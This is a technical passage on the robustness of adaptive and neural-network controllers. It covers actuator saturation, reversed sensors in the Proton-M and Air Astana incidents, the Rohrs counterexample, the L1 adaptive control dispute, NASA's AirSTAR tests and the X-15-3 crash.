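Suppose the actuator in (26) can deliver at most 5 units in either direction, which is more than twice what a controller with the right sign would need. With b = −1 and a start at x = 1, x reaches about 4.3 by the time the controller first pushes hard enough in the right direction. Cancelling the plant's own growth then takes 4.3 of the 5 available units, so x falls only slowly. Because x is large, k rises quickly, and the next reversal comes after about 0.2 seconds. About 1.5 seconds after the start, x has passed 5, and the actuator can no longer bring it back. With an unlimited actuator, the same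 search succeeds from every starting state.

Actuator saturation limits the guarantee even when the controller knows the sign of the input gain. If x′ = x + u and the command cannot exceed 5 in magnitude, no controller can stop |x| from growing once it exceeds 5, so none can have a global guarantee. Learning during saturation can also cause overshoot. With γ = 10 and no leak, an error of 1 raises the weight of a fully active bump by 10 every second, although the plant does not respond. When the actuator leaves its limit, the controller has to undo this growth, and the plant may overshoot while it does.

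Funnel control can also work without knowing the sign of the input gain. It raises the controller's own gain steeply as the error approaches the edge of a chosen band, so input saturation threatens its guarantee, as it does for the barrier functions described earlier. In their survey of funnel control, Berger and colleagues state that the theory implicitly assumes unconstrained inputs.

### Reversed controls and sensors in practice

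The sign of the input gain often follows from physics. In the robot arm of (9), the inertia matrix is positive definite, so a torque on one joint always adds an acceleration of that joint in the same direction. Lozano and Brogliato consider it unrealistic to assume a known sign in general, but they note that engineers who can inject a high-frequency test signal into a stable plant can identify the sign before switching on the adaptive controller. Even when the sign is clear from physics, assembly and maintenance errors can reverse it, because the controller depends on the sign for the whole machine, including its cables and sensors. This has happened in at least two well-documented cases, neither of which involved a neural controller.

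On 2 July 2013, a Russian Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites crashed at the Baikonur Space Center. An interagency commission blamed the crash on three incorrectly installed yaw-rate sensors, which measure how fast the rocket is turning left or right, as Interfax reported in *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013). The sensors were rotated by 180 degrees from their normal position, according to the Investigative Committee of Russia in *Investigation in accident of carrier rocket proton-M with Glonass satellites* (2015). The commission's chairman told TASS that the flight lasted 32 seconds and that the rocket had exceeded its permitted yaw angle by the 13th second.

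A reversed sensor has the same effect as a reversed input gain, because the controller multiplies the measurement by its feedback gain and the plant multiplies the result by g. A simplified model of the yaw angle θ shows what follows if only the rate measurement is reversed:

(28) θ″ = −c₁θ − c₂θ′ becomes θ″ = −c₁θ + c₂θ′

With positive c₁ and c₂, the last term normally damps each swing, but after the reversal it amplifies it. This fits the account in AmericaSpace, in which the control system's attempts to correct the rocket's position made it "swing wildly".

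The chairman said that all six rate sensors on the rocket had passed their mandatory tests. Those tests evidently showed that the sensors worked, but not that they pointed in the right direction. The commission found that the ground checks then in use could not detect the error. The Investigative Committee said that inspectors could have found it only when workers installed the sensors in 2011. A military official had removed installation from the list of mandatory inspections because it had caused no trouble for a long time and staff numbers had fallen.

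In the second case, on 11 November 2018, Air Astana flight 1388, an Embraer 190, took off from the Alverca air base in Portugal after heavy maintenance. It became extremely difficult to control as it entered cloud, although no flight control warning appeared, according to *Final Report E190 manoeuvring NE of Lisbon Portugal, 11 Nov 2018* (2020) by GPIAAF, the Portuguese accident investigation authority. GPIAAF concluded that maintenance staff had installed the control cables incorrectly, which reversed the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. Halldale, which quotes the conclusions, lists the aircraft's design, the instructions for rigging the ailerons and poor oversight of the maintenance as contributing factors.

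According to FlightGlobal, investigators' images based on flight data showed that the aircraft at one point rolled more than 90 degrees to the left while the yoke was turned hard to the right. The pilots regained partial control after switching to direct law, a mode in which the flight computers modify the pilots' commands less, and eventually landed at Beja. All six people on board survived, but the aircraft was a write-off, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

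An ordinary autopilot made the corrections on the Proton, and human pilots, who also began with the wrong sign, made them on the Embraer. The X-15-3 crashed with an adaptive autopilot on board. A controller that searches for the sign might in principle have discovered the reversal on the Proton or the Embraer, but it would have had to do so in flight. The search in (26) took x to seven times its starting value, and an aircraft already rolling past 90 degrees has little room for that. On the ground, someone can check the sign in a few seconds by turning the yoke and watching the ailerons. The Proton's sensors could be checked in a similar way, because each carried an arrow that was supposed to point towards the top of the rocket. The ideal weights and the reconstruction error can't be checked like this.

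## The Rohrs counterexample and dynamics left out of the model

Even a correctly connected machine responds late, because a command has to pass through amplifiers and motors. The delay hardly affects the response to a slow sinusoidal command, but the response to a fast enough one lags by half a cycle, and at that frequency the plant behaves as if its input gain had the wrong sign. Line (1) excludes such delays by letting the command act on x immediately. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that a little extra lag could destabilise adaptive controllers with proofs of global stability.

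### What the proofs assumed

By 1980 several adaptive controllers had such proofs. All the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. This is roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output, each of which adds as much as 90 degrees of lag at high frequencies. The plant x′ = −x + 2u has a relative degree of 1, and a motor between the command and the plant raises it.

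The proofs needed this number so that the designer could make a certain part of the loop positive real. A stable system is positive real if its response to a sinusoid of any frequency lags or leads the input by at most 90 degrees. The average product of input and output is then never negative.

In equation (4), the network's mistake W̃ᵀφ is the input and the tracking error e is the output. The lag between them approaches 90 degrees but never reaches it, so when the update law multiplies φ by e, the product has the right sign on average and the weights move in the right direction. A lag between 90 and 270 degrees would, on average, move them in the wrong direction.

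Positive realness is a demanding assumption because it must hold at every frequency, including those where the model is unreliable. In the journal version of their paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues point out that models of physical systems describe high-frequency phase very inaccurately.

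### A first-order plant with two extra poles

Write s for differentiation with respect to time, so that 2/(s + 1) stands for y′ = −y + 2u. The plant in the counterexample is

(29) y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) u

The second factor could represent an actuator. It settles in about a third of a second and passes constant commands unchanged, so a designer might reasonably ignore it. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), which approaches a constant reference r three times as fast as the plant would on its own. With e = y − y_m, where y_m is the model's output, the controller is

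(30) u = k_r r − K y, K′ = y e, k_r′ = −r e

Without the second factor, K = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the model exactly, and the loop would be stable for every positive K. The second factor restricts stability to K below 17.0, and at that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or 2.6 cycles per second. Rohrs and colleagues started from K = 0.65 and k_r = 1.14, well inside the stable range. The table lists the runs in the journal version.

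| Reference | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Settles |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Unstable within 1,120 seconds |

### Instability through phase lag

At 16.1 radians per second the plant lags by 180 degrees, so raising k_r pushes the output further in the wrong direction. The update law responds to the larger error by raising k_r again. In the first run, the gains and the output's oscillation grew steadily until the loop became unstable, although K was still far below 17.

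Rohrs and colleagues trace this to a sequence of operations they found in every algorithm they examined. The update law multiplies the error by a signal and integrates the product, and the controller multiplies the result by the same signal. Suppose the error is a sin ωt and the signal is b + c sin ωt. Their product contains the constant ac/2, whose integral grows as act/2, so the command contains a sinusoid of amplitude ac²t/2. Given enough time, a small error can produce an arbitrarily large command, and they call this sequence an infinite-gain operator.

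With the reference at 8 radians per second, the lag is also too large at first, at 133 degrees with the starting gains. But it drops below 90 degrees once K exceeds 3.8, and the loop matches its reference model at that frequency when K is about 5.1 and k_r is about 1.3. This is probably why the run settles. At 16.1 radians per second, the lag remains 180 degrees for every stable K.

### Instability through drift

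The other mechanism is the parameter drift described earlier. A disturbance of any frequency can cause this drift, which here eventually pushes K past 17.

The run with the constant disturbance is simple enough to calculate. With the reference at zero, feedback reduces a disturbance d in the measured output to d/(1 + 2K). The model's output is zero, so this is also the error, and

(31) K′ = d²/(1 + 2K)²

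Integrating from 0.65 to 17.0 gives 7,180/d² seconds. For a disturbance of d = 3, that is about 800 seconds, consistent with the published run. For d = 0.1 it would be eight days, and for d = 0.01 more than two years. An adaptive controller could therefore pass a long series of tests and still have this fault.

The 1982 paper reported that much smaller disturbances destabilised the loop, either a sinusoidal one of 5.59 × 10⁻⁶ at 16.1 radians per second or a constant one of 3 × 10⁻⁶. These figures were wrong. In an earlier version of the journal paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thank Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for finding errors in the original simulations. The corrected runs use a sinusoidal disturbance about 90,000 times larger and a constant one about a million times larger. By (31), a constant disturbance of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 25 million years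 to destabilise the loop.

The correction did not change the mechanism, and Rohrs and colleagues still maintained that any persistent disturbance, however small, would eventually cause instability. They also tested a plant with a less well damped fast part, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). If the slow part is unchanged, K can rise only to 4.4 before the loop becomes unstable. With this plant, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t destabilised the loop in about the same time as 0.5 sin 8t had before.

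### The verdict and the replies

In a 1982 paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms could "be used with confidence in a practical control system design", because instability was highly probable. Rohrs (1982) drew the same conclusion in *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper. The journal version is milder and accepts adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

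In a commentary that the journal printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not explain everything. With a constant reference, the two gains could drift, as in Anderson's bursting example, until the feedback gain was too high for the real plant. A sinusoidal reference determines both gains, provided its frequency is low enough for the model to be accurate and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh disturbances. For cases where the reference may not meet these conditions, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off.

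In a 2005 paper on the failures of adaptive control, Anderson also noted that positive realness is a sufficient condition for stability, so a plant that lacks it need not be unstable. Adaptive controllers were already working in practice on plants that surely had unmodelled dynamics. Like Åström, Anderson attributed the failures to poor excitation, or to excitation at frequencies where the model was wrong.

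The run at 8 radians per second supports Anderson's logical point, because the loop settled even though it was not positive real. The drift runs are harder to dismiss, because many controllers routinely hold a constant set point and the theorems included no rule for switching adaptation off. Excitation alone is not enough either, since Rohrs and colleagues note that the references that destabilised their loop met the usual definition of sufficient excitation.

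Anderson drew a broader lesson about overconfident theory. The theorems of 1980 were correct, but they covered only plants whose relative degree the designer knew exactly, and "global stability" sounded like a claim about real machines. Rohrs arguably went too far in the other direction at first, when he concluded from the failure of one proof that the method itself had failed. The two sides soon worked together, and Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote a report entitled *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

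### How slow adaptation has to be

The MIT rule, the gradient method of 1958, shows how the speed of adaptation affects stability. When it adjusts a single gain k in front of plant (29) and the reference is a constant r, the rule becomes k′ = −γ r e once the reference model has settled. On the first-order plant the designer assumes, the loop is stable for any learning rate γ. On the real plant, it is stable only if γr² is below 4.06. With γ = 1, the loop is therefore stable for a reference of 1 but unstable for a reference of 3.

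The remedy is to separate the time scales, so that the gains change much more slowly than the plant, including the part that the model omits. An engineer can then treat the gains as nearly constant and ask only which way they drift on average. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, answer that question with a condition on the signals. For a single adjustable gain, slow adaptation is stable if

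(32) Σ pᵢ hᵢ cos θᵢ > 0

and unstable if the sum is negative. Here pᵢ is the mean square of the signal at each frequency, hᵢ is the factor by which the loop amplifies that frequency, and θᵢ is the lag. Frequencies with a lag below 90 degrees count in favour of stability, and those with a lag between 90 and 270 degrees count against it. Positive realness would make every term non-negative, whereas (32) requires only that the good terms outweigh the bad ones.

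For example, we can hold K at 0.65, let only k_r adapt, and use the reference that caused the first instability. With the loop's response scaled so that a constant passes with a factor of 1, the constant 0.3 contributes 0.09. The sinusoid has a mean square of 1.71, and the loop passes it with a factor of 0.07 and a reversed sign, so it contributes −0.12. The sum is negative, but raising the constant part from 0.3 to 0.4 would make it positive.

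Adapting more slowly does not change the sign of this sum. Kokotovic and colleagues point out that the gains can drift into instability at arbitrarily low learning rates, even with persistently exciting signals. The criterion is also local, because it treats the signals as independent of the gains, which in a feedback loop is justified only near a known solution.

### The repairs and what each one assumes

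One repair for the MIT rule example is normalisation, which here means dividing the update by 1 + r². This keeps the effective learning rate below γ however large the reference is, so any γ below 4.06 is safe. Normalisation matters because the effect of unmodelled dynamics, unlike an outside disturbance, grows with the signals in the loop and has no fixed limit. The textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* divides by a measure of signal size that turns this effect into a bounded disturbance, which a dead zone can then handle. The proof needs a new condition that limits how strong the unmodelled response is relative to the signals. Normalisation also slows adaptation when signals are large, which may be just when the controller needs to adapt.

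A dead zone stops the drift in (31) once the error is below its threshold. In the run with the constant disturbance, a threshold of 0.09 would stop K just below 17. A disturbance of 30 would require a threshold of 0.9, so the designer has to know how large disturbances can be. A leak on K would also work in that run if its rate were at least 0.0004, but this minimum grows with the square of the disturbance.

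Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, reran the original example with three leak-type modifications. Each stabilised the plant only above a minimum setting. For sigma-modification and e-modification, one finds a suitable setting by trial and error. For Nguyen's own method, the optimal control modification, one can calculate the setting ν in the limit of very fast learning. In that limit, the adaptive controller behaves like fixed feedback with K = 2/ν, and ν must exceed 0.117, which again keeps K below 17. But the calculation uses the full transfer function in (29), including the part that the designer was supposed not to know. A comfortable safety margin also reduces accuracy. At Nguyen's preferred setting of 0.426, the output settles at 0.90 for a constant reference of 1.

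Limiting the bandwidth means keeping high frequencies out of the adaptation. Rohrs and colleagues reject the obvious ways to do this. In their analysis, filtering the plant's output leaves the problem unchanged, and filtering the error only lowers the dangerous frequency, because the filter adds lag. Kokotovic and colleagues design the filter to shrink the bad terms in (32) without changing their phase. This can work, but the designer has to know in advance which frequencies are bad.

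Projection puts a ceiling on K directly. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues prove that projection keeps all signals bounded for any bounded reference, on first-order plants with a certain class of unmodelled dynamics. The proof requires the loop to be stable when K is fixed at that ceiling. For plant (29) they set the ceiling at 16.7, just under the limit of 17.0, so they too needed to know the dynamics that the controller ignores.

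With this ceiling, the reference that had caused the first instability no longer destabilized the system. In their simulation, which kept k_r fixed at 1.5, K drifted upwards for 1,378 seconds and then stayed near the ceiling. The result is bounded but hardly useful, because at K = 16.7 the output swings by about 8 in each direction, while the reference model's output swings by 0.34. With a constant reference of 10, the signals remained bounded but never settled, and K repeatedly left the region near the ceiling and returned. A lower ceiling would avoid the strong amplification near K = 17, and there is room for one because the ideal K is only 1.

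Most of these results give up global guarantees in some way. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) found that with unmodelled dynamics, the controller is guaranteed to work only from a limited region of starting states, whose size depends on those dynamics. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. They remove the restriction on starting states for linear plants if every state is measured.

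### Do neural controllers inherit the problem?

Rohrs and colleagues did not examine neural networks, so the argument that neural controllers inherit the problem rests on the mathematics that the controllers share. Without its leak, update law (5) multiplies φ by the error and integrates, and command (3) multiplies the result by φ again. The same sequence produced infinite gain in the counterexample. The argument requires only one component that contains a constant and a sinusoid. The height of a bump contains both if the state oscillates across it, and a network may have thousands of bumps.

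An actuator can limit the learning rates at which the one-variable controller is stable, even though the proof of (8) sets no limit. Suppose the actuator is modeled by the fast factor from (29), placed between the command and the plant in line (1), and φ stays constant with size 1. The network then integrates the error. With k = 5 and no leak, the loop is stable only for learning rates below about 32.

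The earlier settings of γ = 10 and σ = 0.1, which guaranteed only an error below 3.2, remain stable with this actuator. The settings of γ = 5,000 and σ = 0.001 gave a tighter guarantee of 0.14, but they make the loop unstable when the actuator is included, despite the leak.

Drift can also do the same kind of damage as in (31). The slope of the network's output with respect to x acts as a feedback gain. If neighbouring weights drift apart, the slope steepens and the loop can pass its stability limit, even though k is unchanged.

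Neural controllers became an active field in the early 1990s, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov. Control engineers had by then developed the main repairs, which were the leak, the dead zone and projection. Designers of neural controllers adopted them, usually to keep the weights bounded despite the reconstruction error. A bound on the weights helps against unmodelled dynamics only if the loop is stable for every set of weights within it. The standard neural proofs do not address this condition, because their plant model contains no fast dynamics. Gaudio and colleagues compare the problem to generalisation in machine learning, where a model has to handle data that was not used in training. They note that including unmodelled dynamics and limits on state and input complicates the analysis of adaptive controllers and leads to guarantees that are no longer global.

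## The L1 neural controller and the dispute over guaranteed transients

The proofs so far limit a controller's final error but place only weak limits on the transient before it. The transient may decide the outcome after a failure in flight. Slides in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021) put the critical period for control action at two to four seconds. A higher learning rate shortens the transient in theory, but makes the command oscillate. Cao and Hovakimyan (2007), in *Novel L1 Neural Network Adaptive Control Architecture With Guaranteed Transient Performance*, proposed a neural controller that can learn fast without these oscillations. Their theorem limits both the command and the plant's motion throughout the transient.

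### Predictor, fast learning and filter

In one variable, the plant is

(33) x′ = −a x + f(x) + u

and the designer wants x to approach the reference r at the rate a. The controller runs a copy of the plant, the state predictor, with the network's estimate in place of f:

(34) x̂′ = −a x̂ + Ŵᵀφ(x) + u

The predictor starts at the measured x. If x̂ then rises above x, the network has overestimated f, and the update law lowers the active weights:

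(35) Ŵ′ = −γφ(x)(x̂ − x)

with projection to keep the weights inside a chosen ball. The last part is a low-pass filter, which lets the command follow slow changes in the network's output but not fast ones:

(36) u′ = ω(a r − Ŵᵀφ(x) − u)

A larger filter bandwidth ω lets through faster changes. The proof for the predictor still holds with the filter, because u appears identically in (33) and (34) and cancels in their difference. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) describe this as separating adaptation from robustness, with the computer limiting the learning rate and the filter determining how much delay the loop tolerates.

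The filter has a cost, since the controller no longer cancels the fast part of f. That remainder feeds back through the plant and could grow. To exclude this, Cao and Hovakimyan require

(37) L · ‖(1 − C)H‖ < 1

L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the steepest slope it can have. C is the filter ω/(s + ω), and H is the desired response 1/(s + a). The double bars denote the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a linear system can magnify the peak of a signal. The method is named after this norm. For a = 1 and L = 5, the condition requires ω above 7.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If f is known and f(x) = 5x, any ω above 4 gives a stable loop.

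### A bound that shrinks with the learning rate

Let W_B be the radius of the ball that contains the ideal weights. The Lyapunov argument then gives, from the first moment onwards,

(38) |x̂ − x| ≤ √(ε̄²/a² + 4W_B²/γ)

The theorem compares the plant with a reference system, in which a controller that knows f cancels it through the same filter. With a = 1, L = 5 and ω = 20, x stays within 1.75 times the bound in (38) of the reference system's state. For ε̄ = 0.1 and W_B = 10, this limit is 0.39 at a learning rate of 10,000 and 0.18 at 1,000,000. A higher learning rate can't bring it below 0.17, because the reconstruction error remains. The bound on the command is looser. It is 4.9 at the higher learning rate, about half of the largest f that the network in the earlier examples had to cancel.

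The user must measure every state and know L and a further limit on the size of f, as well as the input gain, a limit on the reference and a region containing the ideal weights. The proof also assumes that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate. Cao and Hovakimyan avoid the circular argument about the network's region, but L must hold on that region, and the region's size depends on L.

They simulated a plant with two states and a network of nine bump-shaped functions. The output followed constant and sinusoidal references despite slow and fast disturbances, with no retuning. They did not run the same loop without the network, though the equations suggest this comparison would have mattered.

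### The fixed controller inside the adaptive one

Equation (34) can be solved for the network's output, which is x̂′ + a x̂ − u. Putting this into (36) removes u from the right-hand side and leaves u′ = ω(a r − a x̂ − x̂′). For a start from rest at zero, integration gives

(39) u = −ωx̂ + aω∫(r − x̂)dt

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard fixed design in industry, acting on the predicted state instead of the measured one. Neither f nor the weights appear in it. The network affects the command only through the difference between x̂ and x, which (38) makes small. If the weights were ideal from the start and the reconstruction error were zero, x̂ would equal x and the command would be exactly that of the same PI controller acting on the measured state, so even perfect learning would not improve on that controller.

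The reference system is the plant under this same PI controller, so the theorem limits how far the adaptive controller can deviate from a fixed controller that an engineer could have used instead. The theorem is correct and does guarantee the transient, but the guarantee comes from the filter and from knowing L. With ω = 20 and an intended rate of 1 per second, the PI controller responds at 1.37 per second if f(x) = 5x and at 0.79 if f(x) = −5x, without adapting to either plant.

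Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, start from adaptive control's usual premise that a suitable controller exists but its parameters are unknown and must be estimated. The controller that L1 control converges to has no unknown parameters. In *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, they prove that, for linear plants with measured states, the L1 command equals the command of a PI controller plus a disturbance, whatever the update law. With the standard predictor and update law, the disturbance fades to zero if all signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, so does the L1 controller. For f(x) = 5x and ω = 3, no learning rate stabilises the plant, although the same adaptive scheme without the filter would in theory.

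### The exchange of 2014

Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive control*, analysed a simple plant with measured states and concluded that the filter worsens the bounds on performance and robustness. They added that very high learning rates can cause numerical instability and make the scheme less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois published rebuttals, and a university statement calls the theoretical claims "plainly wrong". In the university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the group argues that an L1 controller, unlike an ordinary PI controller, can raise its integrator gain as far as the processor allows to compensate for rapidly changing uncertainties. The group also argues that L1 suits a broader class of nonlinear plants than fixed robust controllers do, because it doesn't have to invert the desired dynamics.

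A calculation with a = 1, ω = 20 and γ = 10,000 can test the claims about robustness. If the plant is near a set point where f is constant and φ has size 1, all the loops are linear.

| Controller | Largest true input gain, if the designer assumes 1 | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no filter | No limit | 0.1 ms |
| Adaptive, with filter (L1) | 1.05 | 73 ms |
| Fixed PI controller of (39) | No limit | 79 ms |

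The proponents are right that the filter makes fast adaptation far more tolerant of delay. But the fixed controller tolerates slightly more delay, and it stays stable when the input gain is 6 per cent above the assumed value, which would destabilise the L1 loop. In an example from Hovakimyan and colleagues, the gain margin likewise falls towards a factor of 2 as the learning rate rises, while the limiting controller's margin is infinite. The general limit is 1 + a/ω, so a faster filter reduces the margin. This calculation doesn't cover their later design for plants with an unknown input gain, which estimates that gain too.

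The comparison changes when the loop includes the unmodelled actuator dynamics from (29). The L1 controller then tolerates an input gain of up to 1.4 and the PI controller up to 1.5, because the actuator damps the fast oscillation that caused the trouble. Without the filter, the adaptive loop is stable only for learning rates below about 8. Ioannou and colleagues' objection to high learning rates therefore holds in this example, but their objection to the filter does not carry over to fast adaptation. Their numerical warning is easy to confirm, since with the simplest integration method the estimator is stable only for time steps shorter than a/γ, which is 0.1 ms here.

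The reply about rapidly changing uncertainties is weaker. The filter determines how fast the controller can cancel a disturbance, and the PI controller of (39) has the same bandwidth. Inversion also causes no difficulty when all states are measured, since Hovakimyan and colleagues themselves derive a form of the reference controller that contains no unknown parameters. The argument may be stronger when the controller measures only some states, but the Q&A concedes that the stability condition can then be hard to verify and the bounds very conservative.

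The two sides came closest to agreeing on the case where the controller estimates only a disturbance. Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014), in *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, acknowledge that the closed loop is then linear and that "adaptive" may be the wrong word. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2016) continued the argument in *Comments on ‘comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers’*.

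### The AirSTAR flights

NASA tested L1 controllers on AirSTAR, a flight-test system built around a remotely piloted, 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner. The model has two small turbines and a wingspan of 2 m. A computer on the ground receives its measurements by radio and sends back commands. The L1 controllers estimated the uncertainty directly, without a neural network, and updated the estimate 600 times a second.

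On the first flight, in September 2009, the elevator command began to oscillate at 1.4 to 2 cycles per second after the controller took over. Seiler, Dorobantu and Balas, in *Robustness Analysis of an L1 Adaptive Controller*, traced the problem to poor stability margins. The designers had met NASA's requirement of 60 ms of tolerable delay, but on a model whose actuator responded twice as fast as the real one and had no delay. With a corrected model, the controller tolerated 96 ms of delay alone or a gain 2.43 times too high alone, but a gain error of 1.57 combined with a delay of 31.5 ms was enough to destabilise the loop. A redesign based on better models, with added pitch-rate feedback, flew without these oscillations in March 2010.

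Seiler and colleagues could use ordinary linear analysis because the controller was almost linear and fixed. Its update law multiplied the prediction error by a constant matrix, and its other parts were a linear predictor and linear filters. At low frequencies, the result resembled integral control of the angle of attack. The control law also contained an inverse of part of the desired dynamics, although the Q&A presents L1 control as avoiding such an inverse. The Q&A also says the controller flew without gain scheduling, but Seiler and colleagues describe one gain that varied with airspeed and angle of attack.

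Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report on later versions in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*. In September 2010, a pilot flew landings onto a simulated runway, starting 550 m away, 30 m up and 27 m to one side. For some landings, the engineers moved control surfaces automatically to make the aircraft less stable and halved its pitch control. The pilot rated each landing on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 means loss of control.

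| Aircraft | Pilot's stick connected directly to the surfaces | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 |
| Neutrally stable | 10 | 5 |
| Unstable | No rating reported | 7 |

The L1 controller's ratings were among the best in the programme. It also followed commanded steps between 15 and 20 degrees of angle of attack, beyond the stall. In May 2011 it helped the pilot hold the aircraft near the point where control was lost, and the pilot then recovered from the departure.

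These are good results in difficult conditions, but the comparison is with no feedback. To show that adaptation produced them, NASA would have needed to fly a fixed linear controller with the same bandwidth. The only trade-off Gregory and colleagues quantify is in the filter's bandwidth. Raising it improved tracking near the stall but cut the tolerable delay from 146 to 116 ms, much as it would with a fixed controller.

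Later projects combine L1 control with other learning methods. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly programme, an aircraft builds its aerodynamic model during flight. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan) uses an L1 controller to compensate for errors in that model. A University of Illinois project adds an L1 controller to policies trained by reinforcement learning, to help robots cope with changed surroundings. In both projects, another component does the main learning, and the L1 loop corrects that component's errors as far as the filter's bandwidth allows.

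## Adaptive controllers in flight, from the X-15 to small drones

The AirSTAR model was uncrewed, so an oscillating controller put no pilot at risk. Pilots have also flown adaptive controllers on full-size aircraft, at first without a stability proof and later with one. With or without a proof, the engineers needed a way to protect the aircraft if the controller adapted badly.

### How the MH-96 changed its gains

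The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air and hardly at all near the edge of space, so the input gain of (23) varied enormously within a single flight. Two of the three aircraft had fixed feedback gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the Honeywell MH-96 controller, which adjusted its gains in flight.

The MH-96 did not estimate how effective the surfaces were. It kept each gain about as high as it could go without making the loop oscillate. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe a filter that picked out oscillations near the natural frequency of the loop driving the surface. A motor then changed the gain k roughly according to

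(40) k′ = c(s₀ − |s|)

where |s| is the size of the oscillation, s₀ is a fixed threshold and c sets the speed of the change. In a quiet loop the gain rose, and when an oscillation grew the gain came down. There was no Lyapunov proof behind this rule, or any other mathematical proof of stability.

Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the frequencies the filter detects, so they could push the gain lower than necessary. This usually did little harm, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. A large, slow signal was more dangerous because it could saturate the electronics and keep the filter from detecting the oscillation. The gain would then rise past the stability limit.

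The system had a good record before the accident. Thompson and Welsh count only two lasting failures in 65 flights, each affecting a single axis. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in most conditions but preferred it in thin air, where its higher gains damped the aircraft's motion before re-entry forces built up.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a mission planned to reach 76 km. About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance began, probably in an experiment in a wing pod, and repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains down.

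Lower gains alone would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but the MH-96 also used its average gain to control when the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in air too thin for control surfaces were available. It armed them above 90 per cent of maximum gain and disarmed them below 60 per cent. By lowering the gain, the noise kept the thrusters off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed this.

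Shortly after the highest point of the flight, Adams began using a separate manual control for the thrusters. According to Thompson and Welsh, he apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft away from its direction of flight until it was travelling sideways. The automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been on. At 73 km the aircraft went into a spin.

The X-15 came out of the spin at about 37 km. By then all the gains had climbed to their maximum, because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had masked the oscillations that normally lowered the gains. As the air thickened and the control surfaces became more effective, the pitch gain should have fallen, but it stayed high and the loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. These surfaces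 controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 18 km, and he died.

Thompson and Welsh put only part of the blame on the controller. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final instability, and an all-electric stick might have. But the controller was supposed to work despite such practical limits. In their view the system "functioned as designed", but the design had not allowed for this combination of events. In lecture slides, Hovakimyan blames an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust, though "stable" seems too strong a word for a loop that ended in a sustained oscillation.

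To prove stability, the designers would have had to write down their assumptions about the actuators, and someone might then have noticed that the gain could rise while the actuators were saturated. The proof would not have covered the thruster logic or the cockpit display, which had put the aircraft into the spin.

### A redesign made with hindsight

Forty years later, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with the MH-96, then replaced the MH-96 in the simulation with a modern adaptive controller designed from a Lyapunov proof. The new update law calculates how much of the tracking error comes from saturated actuators and uses only the rest to adjust the gains. It requires the actuator limits, the sign of each control surface's effect and a bound on the adaptive gains.

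The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With the simulated MH-96, the aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and began to spin. With the new controller, it completed the flight, although the damaged surface could deliver the equivalent of only 6 degrees of deflection and the controls were at or near their limits for long periods.

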